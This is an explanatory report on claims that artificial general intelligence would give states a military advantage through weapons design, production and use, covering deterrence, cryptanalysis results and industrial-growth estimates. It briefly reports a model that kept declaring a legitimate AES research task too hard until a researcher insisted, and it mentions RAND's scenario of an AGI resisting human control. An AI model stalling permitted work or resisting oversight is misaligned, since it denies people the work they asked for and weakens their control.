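# Artificial general intelligence and military advantage: weapons design, production, use and the case for early restraint

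## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as a capable person. Since the 1980s, a small number of engineers, physicists and defence analysts have argued that AGI would change the balance of military power between states. They say it would design better weapons than human engineers can, build them faster than factories staffed by people can, and use them better than human commanders, pilots and analysts do. They usually conclude that the first state to have AGI could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states, including those with nuclear weapons.

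The three parts depend on one another. A new design has no military use until a factory builds it, and a faster factory with old designs only produces more of the old weapons. Even together, the three parts don't establish the conclusion. A state could lead in design, production and use and still be deterred from attacking a rival whose nuclear missiles it cannot find. Or its lead could last a year, which is not long to re-equip an army. Anyone who accepts the conclusion must therefore also believe that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence and that the lead would last. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), accepts much of the claim but not the conclusion. He argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely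 invade a nuclear-armed equal.

### Drexler and Gubrud

The idea came out of early writing on nanotechnology. In 1986 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about "assemblers", hypothetical tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. Drexler also wrote that AI systems could design weapons, plan strategy or fight, but he assigned production mostly to the assemblers.

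Eleven years later, Gubrud (1997) discussed the military side at length in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud, then in the University of Maryland's physics department, wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. It contains an early use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", though the phrase did not spread from there. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it as a title for the book *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after that, so people came up with the phrase at least twice.

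Gubrud defines advanced AGI as AI that is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where the work would otherwise need a human mind. The systems need not be conscious or copy the brain, and they need only the abilities their job requires. The criterion is whether a system can take a person's place. His examples include organising a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. A few lines later he turns to engineering and imagines a machine that reasons through a problem without a break while connected directly to databases, fast calculators and robotic test benches.

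Gubrud argued that this would matter so much because people, far more than materials or technology, set the scale of industrial production and military operations. People also set the pace of weapons development during the Cold War, he argued. Even engineers who are convinced that the enemy is evil and mean to work around the clock get tired, make mistakes and go home to rest. Populations resist senseless wars and the cost of arms races. Computers had so far only multiplied what people could do, and there had never been what Gubrud called "a general replacement for the human brain".

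The other half of Gubrud's argument is that AI can be copied. Each human engineer takes some twenty years to educate. Once one AI system can do the job, its owner can copy it as many times as the available machines allow, and can set networks of copies to work on one large problem. Today the main limit on copying would be compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI. Electronic signals also travel about a million times faster than signals between neurons. For these reasons Gubrud thought that a machine that merely equalled human intelligence would probably exceed human capability.

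Gubrud offered this as an observation about the Cold War and gave no figures. It is more plausible for some jobs than for others. More minds would speed up drafting and calculation, but they would do less to shorten a flight test, because the flight itself takes a set time. He accepted that a fully automated war machine would still have limits, but he expected them to be far beyond past experience, and he thought most countries had the natural resources for an arsenal many times larger than any yet built. Whether he was right depends on how much of a weapons programme's time is spent thinking, which he did not try to measure.

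He also thought it unlikely that any nation would ever gain a decisive lead, though others have drawn that conclusion from arguments like his. He was writing about nanotechnology but said that most of his points also applied to advanced AI. He expected nuclear weapons to keep deterring attack until the new technology was very refined, and thought politicians might not have the nerve to test that deterrence. Rivals would meanwhile be hurrying to catch up, so even a country that put everything into the race would lead by a few years at most. He called the assumption of a one-sided advantage a common fallacy among people who imagine future weapons, and he thought the Gulf War of 1991 had encouraged it. The United States and its allies won that war with few losses, but against an outnumbered opponent with no allies and equipment a generation old. Their victory did not show how the same arsenal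 would fare against an equal.

Gubrud feared a confrontation between rough equals. In his conference abstract, he argued that military production fully automated by AI would make such a confrontation unstable, because each side would feel pressure to start building up first. On this view, because each side may fear that the other can win with AGI, it is dangerous even if neither can.

### RAND's five problems

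The best-known recent statement of the claim comes from Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American non-profit research organisation that has long worked on nuclear strategy. They published a paper in February 2025, and Mitre presented its argument to a US Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He began by asking what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a model that could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. He then set out five national security problems.

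1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly produce a new weapon that gives its first owner a large advantage.
2. Systemic shifts: as armed forces adopt AGI widely, it might change what makes a state powerful and so alter the global balance.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. Artificial entities: an AGI might act with enough independence to count as an actor in its own right, possibly one that resists human control.
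5. Instability: the race to build AGI might itself bring on a conflict, whatever the technology turns out to do.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts are the two problems that concern military advantage between states, and they differ in how much being first matters. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that one attack leaves the enemy unable to strike back by the same means. Being first is decisive with such a weapon, but it may matter little in a systemic shift. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's work on how military technology spreads, and concludes from it that the ability to adopt an invention has mattered more than making the breakthrough. Mitre has in mind broad changes in whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, whether a few precise weapons beat many crude ones, and whether armies do better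 with central command or with local initiative. A country could reach AGI second and still come out ahead on all of these if its army reorganised faster. The prospect of systemic shifts therefore supports the idea that AGI would change military power, but weakens the idea that the first state to have it would dominate.

Mitre described all five problems as things AGI "might" or "could" do, and gave no probabilities. His testimony argues for planning because the consequences would be so large if AGI came. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, records his warning that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a government that moved AGI research into secure military facilities to keep it from amateurs would look to its rivals as if it had a secret weapons programme. Some of Mitre's advice could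 have a similar effect. In the recorded version of his testimony, he urged the US government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to prepare for the possibility that China gets ahead. This is sensible advice for the United States, but the Chinese government would find the same advice equally sensible for itself.

### General intelligence, superintelligence and autonomous weapons

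Writers on the subject do not share one definition of AGI. Kreps and colleagues let each contributor to their collection choose a definition, and noted that most described a system that performs valuable or important tasks at or above the human level, across a general rather than a narrow range, and with some autonomy. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, defines it as human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks, and calls the threshold unknown and potentially unknowable. That may not matter much for military purposes, because a general can ask directly whether AI can run a shipyard or plan an air campaign, which is roughly Gubrud's test.

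Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Its breadth distinguishes it from older systems that beat everybody at one thing. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives the examples of Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated the world champion in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University Press, treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. The difference matters here because a state with AGI has, in effect, a very large and tireless staff of ordinary competence, while a state with superintelligence might have weapons that its rivals' experts could not have thought of. One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and its abilities grow rapidly. Gubrud mentioned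 the possibility in 1997. Claims about a decisive advantage often depend on the unstated assumption that such an explosion will happen.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official American usage. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Agencies have followed the order unevenly, often using both terms on one page, and Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. A Pentagon document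 from late 2026 that mentions super intelligence is therefore probably about ordinary AI, whereas this report uses the word in its older sense.

AGI is also different from the autonomous weapons that armies already have. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar that switches on. It does only that job, and cannot design its successor, run the plant that makes it, or work out whether the radar was worth attacking. Gubrud made the same distinction. He listed guns that fire themselves on detecting an enemy among the obvious improvements to existing arms, but he was more concerned about machines that could replace people throughout the war economy. Autonomous weapons relate to only part of the claim's third element, the use of weapons.

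### Deterrence and the two kinds of instability

Whether any of this could give one state command over the rest depends first on nuclear weapons. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The standard means is a missile submarine, which an attacker cannot destroy without finding it. Cold War strategists thought the ability to hide these submarines was profoundly stabilising. A disarming first strike destroys or disables all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. If neither side can carry one out, neither gains by starting a nuclear war. To have a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state would need either the ability to carry out a disarming strike or a defence good enough to stop any retaliation.

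Strategists distinguish two ways a standoff can go wrong. Gubrud defines one of them, arms-race instability, as a situation in which a small lead in numbers of weapons or in the next generation of technology brings a large advantage, so each side feels pressed to build faster. A race is stable when a rival will match any extra effort and the balance barely depends on who is slightly ahead. The late Cold War was stable in this sense, even though the world's stockpile peaked in the mid-1980s at tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. The superpowers had no reason to build faster, although Gubrud reckoned they could have multiplied their production several times over.

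Crisis instability is a situation in which striking first brings a large advantage, so each side fears waiting. The first move could be an all-out attack, but mobilising, moving forces forward or seizing a key position can have the same effect if the other side cannot undo it. When long-range missiles arrived at the end of the 1950s, American planners had to assume that a surprise attack might destroy their bombers and missiles before any of them left the ground. A government in that position has a reason to launch its weapons on an unconfirmed report of an attack.

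A standoff can be stable in a crisis but unstable as an arms race. For example, two states may have submarines that are safe today while each works on an AI system that might be able to locate the other's submarines in three years. Neither gains anything by attacking now, but both have a strong reason to race. As one nears success, the other has more reason to attack before its own submarines become vulnerable, and the race can turn into a crisis.

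Neither side in such a case has to want a war. In what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself threaten others, who respond in kind, leaving all of them less secure. Gubrud thought a nuclear power would alarm its rivals even by building deep shelters for its whole population, since a country that can survive retaliation has less to fear from starting a war. States can try to escape the dilemma by agreeing on limits, as he hoped they would, but such agreements need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying.

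## How general AI could speed up weapons design

General AI would speed up some weapons programmes much more than others, because the share of mental work varies widely. Writing attack software is mostly mental work, so an AI that did all of that work in an afternoon would nearly finish the job. Developing a jet engine or a warhead also takes years of ordering metal, waiting for parts and testing hardware to destruction, so most of the schedule would remain.

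### From requirement to approval

An air force that wants a new missile begins with a requirement, a statement of what the missile must hit, from how far away, in what weather and at what price. Analysts work this out by studying enemy defences, running war games and estimating costs, and a general AI could do all of that. But the process also includes bargaining between branches of the armed forces and waiting for a legislature that votes money once a year. A faster designer can't speed up either of these, so the time they take belongs with the physical work in a schedule.

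Concept design consists almost entirely of thinking. Engineers compare engines, wings and guidance systems, and each choice constrains the others. For example, a bigger warhead needs more fuel, and the extra weight means fewer types of aircraft can carry the missile. A human team usually has time to work out only a few designs in detail, while AI could work out thousands. Its owner would then need a good way to choose among them.

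Next, engineers simulate the chosen design on a computer to see how it would fly, heat up and break. They describe its shape and materials in a form the program accepts, choose the conditions, run the calculation and investigate any odd results. AI could take over all of these tasks, but the calculation itself can occupy a supercomputer for days. Finishing the design sooner would not shorten that time or the wait for the machine.

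AI can only partly shorten the time it takes to build and test a prototype. The team has to buy alloys, machine and assemble the parts, and wait for adhesives to cure. AI can write the drawings and the instructions for the machine tools, and can spot parts that won't fit, but suppliers still deliver late. Then come tests in wind tunnels and on engine stands, followed by flights over a range that has to be booked months ahead and closes in bad weather. Some tests are inherently slow. To learn whether a missile will still work after ten years in a bunker, engineers can use heat to age it faster, but only to the extent that they trust heat to reproduce the effects of time. AI could analyse a flight's data overnight instead of over several weeks, and could reduce the number of flights by working out which test would teach the team most.

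To approve a weapon, officials mostly read the test evidence and decide whether the weapon is safe to store and reliable enough to buy. AI could read all the evidence in minutes, but the tests have to be run first, and governments want a named person to answer for the decision.

### How much time faster thinking saves

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the saving:

total time = (thinking time ÷ speed-up) + physical time

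Suppose the missile takes ten years, of which four are thinking and six are physical work. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the four years become 0.4 and the whole programme takes 6.4. If simulation also replaces half of the physical work, the programme takes 3.4 years. For a software weapon that needs nine years of thinking and one of physical work, faster thinking alone cuts the total from ten years to 1.9. These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

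| Programme | Thinking at human speed | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile (4 years thinking, 6 physical) | 10 years | 6.4 years | 6.04 years |
| Missile, with simulation replacing half the physical work | 7 years | 3.4 years | 3.04 years |
| Software weapon (9 years thinking, 1 physical) | 10 years | 1.9 years | 1.09 years |

For the missile, speeding up thinking a hundredfold instead of tenfold saves only about four more months. Even instant thinking would leave six years of physical work. If simulation replaced half of that work, it would save three years with ordinary human designers, nearly as much as a tenfold speed-up in thinking. So anyone who expects AI to transform the design of physical weapons, and not only of software, has to believe it will cut the physical work too.

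General AI might shorten weapons programmes by improving the first design. Engineers revise a design when it fails a test, so a better first design would need fewer rounds of revision and testing. The time spent on building and testing also depends partly on government choices. In early 1991 the US Air Force took a new bunker-piercing bomb from approval to combat within weeks, using old artillery barrels for the casings. Ten-year programmes include a lot of waiting that governments accept in peacetime, and a frightened government could remove some of it with or without AI.

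However, designers may use the time that general AI saves to attempt more ambitious weapons instead of finishing early. An air force could well ask for a more advanced missile, for example, with more new parts to test.

### Many copies of one designer

If the owner of one skilled AI designer can copy it, as Gubrud expected, design could speed up tenfold without any copy thinking ten times as fast as an engineer. A hundred copies would start with everything the original knew about the project, whereas a hundred newly hired engineers would have to be taught by people who stop their own work to do it. The copies could also follow up options that a human team would drop for lack of staff. In a human team, specialists in heat and electronics trade documents and meet once a week, and they miss problems that involve both fields. One system could know both fields well enough to notice such problems,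 for example a cooling duct that runs through the antenna.

Copies of an AI system help less when each step depends on the result of the one before. They also have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Members of a human team with varied backgrounds are less likely to all make the same mistake.

### Designs that nobody can test

How much physical work simulation could replace depends on what engineers have already measured. A simulation combines equations with measured quantities, such as how quickly an alloy weakens as it heats. Its predictions can be excellent within the range of those measurements but are educated guesses beyond it.

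Work on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, combines physical tests with computer models. At Sandia, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, engineers heat samples of heat-shield material with a jet of plasma. According to Sandia Lab News, a modelling team then used the data to build a detailed computer model of a vehicle in flight, and another team used that model's results to train a simpler one. Designers can try many shapes on a computer this way, but the models depend on data from the physical tests. Some temperatures are too high to reproduce in a laboratory, and the University of Utah (2025) describes a $16 million project to predict how materials behave in such heat. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, funds the project.

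Simulation would help less with a wonder weapon than with an improved version of an existing missile. The missile has decades of data behind it, so simulation might well replace half of its tests. No such data exists for a weapon that works on a new principle, so the more original the design, the more prototypes its developers have to build and test to destruction, and the less the 3.4-year figure applies.

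Weapons can fail in combat when armed forces skip the tests. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a new torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had hardly ever fired with a live warhead because torpedoes were expensive. The torpedoes ran too deep, exploded too early or failed to explode when they hit ships. The Navy needed nearly two years of war to find and fix the faults, partly because each fault hid another. The designers were competent, and more design work would probably not have revealed all the faults.

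A state can't fully test some weapons before using them. It can fire interceptors at a few practice missiles, but not at a real attack by hundreds of missiles accompanied by decoys. It can rehearse a cyberattack on a copy of an enemy's network, but the real network may have changed since spies last saw it. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud mocked people who assume their imagined superweapons "will work without a hitch" against an enemy who behaves as expected, recalling cartoons from the 1980s in which Soviet missiles rose gracefully into the path of American interceptors.

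The people most impressed by AI's military potential tend to overlook this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". Its examples of possible superweapons include a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure, advanced drones, and a missile defence that leaves an enemy unable to strike back. The formula above implies that AI would bring these forward by very different amounts. Most of the work on the cyberweapon is thinking, while the missile defence needs a great deal of hardware and could never be fully tested.

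Still, an untested weapon can have effects without being used, because the other side can't be sure it would fail. A careful government might refuse to stake its survival on a weapon tested only in simulation, yet be alarmed by a rival's. Gubrud thought that untested and secret arsenals would undermine each side's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

### Mathematics and cryptography

If the formula is roughly right, AI should have advanced furthest in fields where nobody has to build anything, and by late 2026 it had. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions that result and similar ones from Google and OpenAI, then describes the company's work on cryptography. Armed forces rely on this kind of mathematics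 to keep orders secret and to prove who sent them.

The main target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a way to prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. An Anthropic researcher set several copies of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to work on it with published papers and mathematical software. The copies found and checked an attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage charges. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's kind of mathematics, and mostly advised on matters such as how to keep track of ideas.

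The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure underlying HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK. For a small version of the scheme, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys remain impractical to break. But to be as secure as its designers intended, HAWK would need keys twice as long, which removes much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

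The work on HAWK also gives some support to the argument about copies, since a single copy might have stopped too early. Two copies looked into the idea that led to the attack. One dropped it as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and after further exchanges both reached the same result.

A second experiment, which went less smoothly, targeted AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data secret. Cryptographers study AES by attacking weakened versions of it. The first runs ended with messages that the task was too hard because so many people had already studied AES. A researcher, who was not a cryptographer, had to reply several times that the aim was to find something difficult and new. The model then produced an attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The attack has no practical use, since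 it would need an impossible amount of data. The researcher's persistence solved the initial problem, which more copies of the model would not have done if they had all stopped for the same reason.

The HAWK result was also easier to check than the AES one. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is far too large to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that an idea from one week of machine work was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green judged the results "very different in quality" in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026).

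HAWK was not in use anywhere, so breaking it gave nobody a weapon. A later discovery came closer to providing one. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. They had reported the flaws to the US government and were withholding their methods.

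Because of that secrecy, outsiders can't judge how much of the work the models did or how close the findings are to a usable attack. To exploit the findings, a state would still have to intercept the right messages and find the computing power. But the episode fits the software row of the table, because most of the attacker's work is thinking, while the defenders have to replace cryptography in an enormous number of machines. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to replace it in their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

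### The nuclear weapons laboratories

Full tests are scarcest for nuclear weapons. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, its three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) came to rely on simulation, smaller experiments and the records of old tests. They have therefore long used computers in place of physical work, and they took up machine learning early. According to Livermore, its Vidya project, which began in 2019, develops machine-learning tools to make design more efficient and to support decisions about the stockpile.

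A newer Livermore system, the Multi-Agent Design Assistant, takes a request in plain language and writes the full set of inputs for a physics simulation. Writing these inputs is the laborious part of the simulation step, and the laboratory has automated much of it. Its developers have applied the system to fusion experiments, in which lasers compress a tiny capsule of fuel. Jon Belof, a Livermore physicist who leads the work, described the idea to NEI Magazine as "semi-autonomous AI systems working alongside the human".

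Fusion also provides the laboratories' best published case of AI predicting a physical result. In December 2022 an experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory achieved ignition, meaning the fuel released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. The laboratory reports that an AI-driven model had predicted this days ahead. The model had good data to work from because the experiment was a modest change from earlier ones at the same facility, and physicists still had to fire the lasers to test the prediction.

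Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) similarly proposes to train advanced models on the laboratory's experimental records, including its "unique weapons testing data", and to speed up design, experiments and production. If this works, countries that tested many weapons during the Cold War will have an advantage that a newcomer with equally good AI can't easily copy. The proposal gives no figures for how much time it would save.

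The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and equips them with AI. Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, reports that the Energy Department is already deploying AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, across the laboratories. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, wants to use the Genesis Mission to improve warhead designs, discover materials and speed up production. But Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, writes that developing a thermonuclear warhead still takes years and that no "silver bullet" is likely to change this.

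### Missiles and materials

The clearest published example in missile engineering is Aires Tide, the test vehicle in the title of Williams's article. It is an 11-foot-tall cone with no warhead, designed to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. The three weapons laboratories built it with an NNSA factory in Kansas City to demonstrate what AI and 3D printing could do together.

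In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained that his team connected an AI model to its simulation programs. For example, if an engineer wanted to hold the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat, the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Engineers had previously spent most of their time setting up such runs by hand. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* adds that AI tools designed the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where the sensors went. A 3D printer then made the body in less than six days, as seven nested pieces of heat-resistant nickel alloy.

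According to Sandia, the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, about five times faster than the usual two years or so. NNSA (2026) described the process as seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. If thinking ten times faster explained the whole drop from 24 months to five, thinking would have had to take up 21 of the original 24 months. That seems unlikely for an 11-foot metal cone, so the printer must have saved much of the time.

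The tests were also fairly gentle. In May, about seven months after the start, the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at 32,000 feet and recovered one of them. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 metres per second, while the warhead of an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000 metres per second. Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator, not a product. It demonstrates a quick route to a first prototype, but those five months included nothing like the long series of tests needed before anyone would trust a weapon.

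Turner said that one of the main difficulties was getting the different laboratories to share design files. Faster design does not shorten that sort of delay unless somebody also reorganises the institutions.

The time saved in materials research is more striking, though it comes at an earlier stage. Los Alamos researchers used Venado, one of the Aires Tide supercomputers, to build models that predict the forces between atoms in a material. The automated process could produce a new model within 24 hours, which the laboratory says would otherwise have taken weeks. Engineers can use such a model to look for a promising alloy, but factories still have to make the alloy in quantity and find out whether it cracks.

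Chemical and biological weapons, which international treaties ban, also require both thinking and laboratory work. AI could shorten the research and help with the laboratory work. In a Los Alamos National Laboratory study with OpenAI, non-experts in a real laboratory followed AI guidance to make insulin with bacteria, and Los Alamos concluded that such help could also serve malicious purposes. A successful laboratory exercise is still far from a weapon that an army could rely on. Gubrud doubted that engineered germs would decide a war between advanced states, since they would endanger their makers and do little harm to an enemy whose war machine ran without people. The greater concern, raised by Mitre, is that AI could put these weapons within reach of amateurs.

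### Assisting engineers and replacing them

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on whether AI assists engineers or replaces them. An engineer with an AI assistant still reads, checks and decides at human speed. In the AES experiment, the model took about a week and the people who checked its work took nearly a month. If the model had found the attack instantly, the whole job would have been only about a fifth shorter. To get close to a tenfold speed-up, an organisation has to let AI do most of the checking too, or work on problems like HAWK, where a computer can check whether an attack works by running it.

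In mathematics and cryptography, AI has replaced most of the specialist's work. The HAWK attack would ordinarily have needed an expert in that branch of mathematics, but Anthropic managed with a project manager from a neighbouring field. The Los Alamos team fully automated one narrow task, building its models of materials. In weapons engineering, the published cases show AI only assisting. On Aires Tide, AI offered options, and engineers chose the design, arranged the printing and ran the tests. No laboratory has announced a weapon, or even a test vehicle, that AI took from requirement to approval with people only observing. Secret programmes may be further along, but they also depend on wind tunnels and weather for testing.

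Williams writes that AI can support human decision-makers in the nuclear weapons programme but never replace their expertise and accountability. Other governments need not adopt this policy. A state that let AI approve its own designs would save the time human experts spend checking them, but would risk going to war with a defective weapon like the Mark 14 torpedo.

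## Automated weapons production

Once a weapon passes its tests, making it in quantity takes factories with machines, materials, power and staff. The supply of skilled workers limits production because, unlike machines, they can't be manufactured. Gubrud expected AI to remove that limit.

### Gubrud's doubling argument

A factory that runs without people can make tanks, or it can make the machines for a second factory. If each factory takes a year to copy itself, there are two after one year, four after two and eight after three. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud called a fully automated production system "by definition potentially self-replicating". This is true only if the system includes mines, smelters and chip plants as well as the assembly hall, since a tank plant that buys its steel from outside can't copy itself.

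Now suppose two equal rivals both have such a system, and one starts expanding later. When the second starts, the first has already doubled several times, and the number of doublings is the lag divided by the doubling time. This gives:

ratio of forces = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

In Gubrud's terms, each generation of copying that a state misses roughly halves its forces relative to its rival's. The ratio then stays constant as both sides grow, but the gap in the number of weapons widens.

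| Doubling time | Ratio of forces after a six-month lag | Lag that produces a ratio of 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.07 to 1 | 7.9 years |
| 20 months | 1.23 to 1 | 2.6 years |
| 1 year | 1.41 to 1 | 19 months |
| 1 month | 64 to 1 | 7 weeks |

The last column matters because Gubrud thought an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a surprise attack to succeed. A government that falls behind has most of a decade to notice and respond if output doubles every five years, but less than two months if it doubles every month.

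The formula exaggerates the early effect of a lag because states already own weapons. If both rivals have ten years' worth of output in storage and can double production every year, a leader with a six-month head start has only 3 percent more weapons one year after it starts and 31 percent more after five years. The formula also fails when the leader runs short of materials or energy, because the other side can then catch up.

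Gubrud's most alarming numbers depend on molecular nanotechnology, which does not exist. He imagined tiny machines that could copy themselves in perhaps fifteen minutes. At that rate, a delay of one hour would leave a state outnumbered 16 to 1, and a whole build-up might take a day. He wrote in 1997 that nobody was close to building such machines. He thought AI alone might still lead to "essentially the same dilemmas", but expected ordinary factories to copy themselves much more slowly. He didn't estimate how slowly, so nobody can tell which row of the table applies.

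### Estimates of the doubling time

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, described an "industrial explosion" in which robot factories build more robot factories. They estimated a doubling time of about a year with existing physical technology. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure by a more detailed method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The paper assumes that AGI invents nothing new and argues that it could operate robots.

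Binder starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the equipment each industry owns. He replaces wages with the cost of robots and computer chips, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it put all its output into expansion. Americans currently consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless now because nobody would be available to staff them, but robots could do that work. Binder finds that output could then double roughly every year.

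In his longer account, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, he estimates that output would double in about 15 months if factories keep their present hours, and in under 11 months if they run around the clock. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, doubling would take just over two years at present hours.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, approaches the question through the return on investing in robots. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of somebody paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. The Forethought paper concludes that the robot population could well double within months. It also notes that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days.

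Binder's tables are a better basis for an estimate than a robot's payback time or the growth rate of duckweed. A robot that pays for itself in six weeks has not built another robot in that time, because someone still has to make the motors. The return would also fall as robots became more common and their work became cheaper. Duckweed shows that the laws of physics allow very fast copying, but it doesn't need a steel industry to reproduce, as robots would.

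Even so, Binder's one-year figure applies to an economy that has already reorganised for growth. The present American economy provides a lot of housing and health care and makes comparatively few machine tools. His *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the transition and finds that energy output would probably take four to five years to double, then two or three more to double again. Binder writes elsewhere that a two-year head start means four times the production, but that holds only once the yearly doublings have begun. Energy output does not double in the first two years of his model, so a short lead would matter least at the beginning.

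Weapons output could rise sooner than energy output, since machinery and metal production double within months in the same model. But machines used to make shells can't make more machines at the same time. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and if the other half went into weapons, a six-month lag would produce a ratio of only 1.23 to 1 between the leading and lagging states. A state that builds few weapons now might therefore have the largest arsenal in ten years.

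### Energy, minerals, explosives and chips

Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to expand, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. Oil would run short first. Binder calculates that building the factories and machines for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. A country could switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power, but at today's costs its doubling time would then be closer to two years than one.

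Minerals are less of an obstacle in his model. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so growth would hardly slow even if copper and nickel mines needed two or three times as much equipment per tonne. However, the model leaves out politics. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in drone motors, so a rival of China could run short of them even if there is plenty in the ground.

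Shells and missiles also need explosives and propellant, which come from a few specialised plants. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and came to rely on imports. A shortage like this may not show up in national tables, because explosives are a tiny part of the chemical industry. Safety rules keep explosives plants far apart and limit how much each can hold. If the plants had no workers to protect, a government might relax the rules and build faster, but one accident could then destroy several plants.

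Binder's readers argued most about chips. Some thought the main bottleneck would be the most advanced chips, whose production takes years to expand. He replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted he hadn't studied them in detail. His estimate also depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. On his central assumption, a server costing about $425,000, including its building and cooling, replaces more than a hundred workers. But plausible values for the computing requirement span a factor of 10,000, and if it were a hundred times higher than he assumes, each server would replace about one worker.

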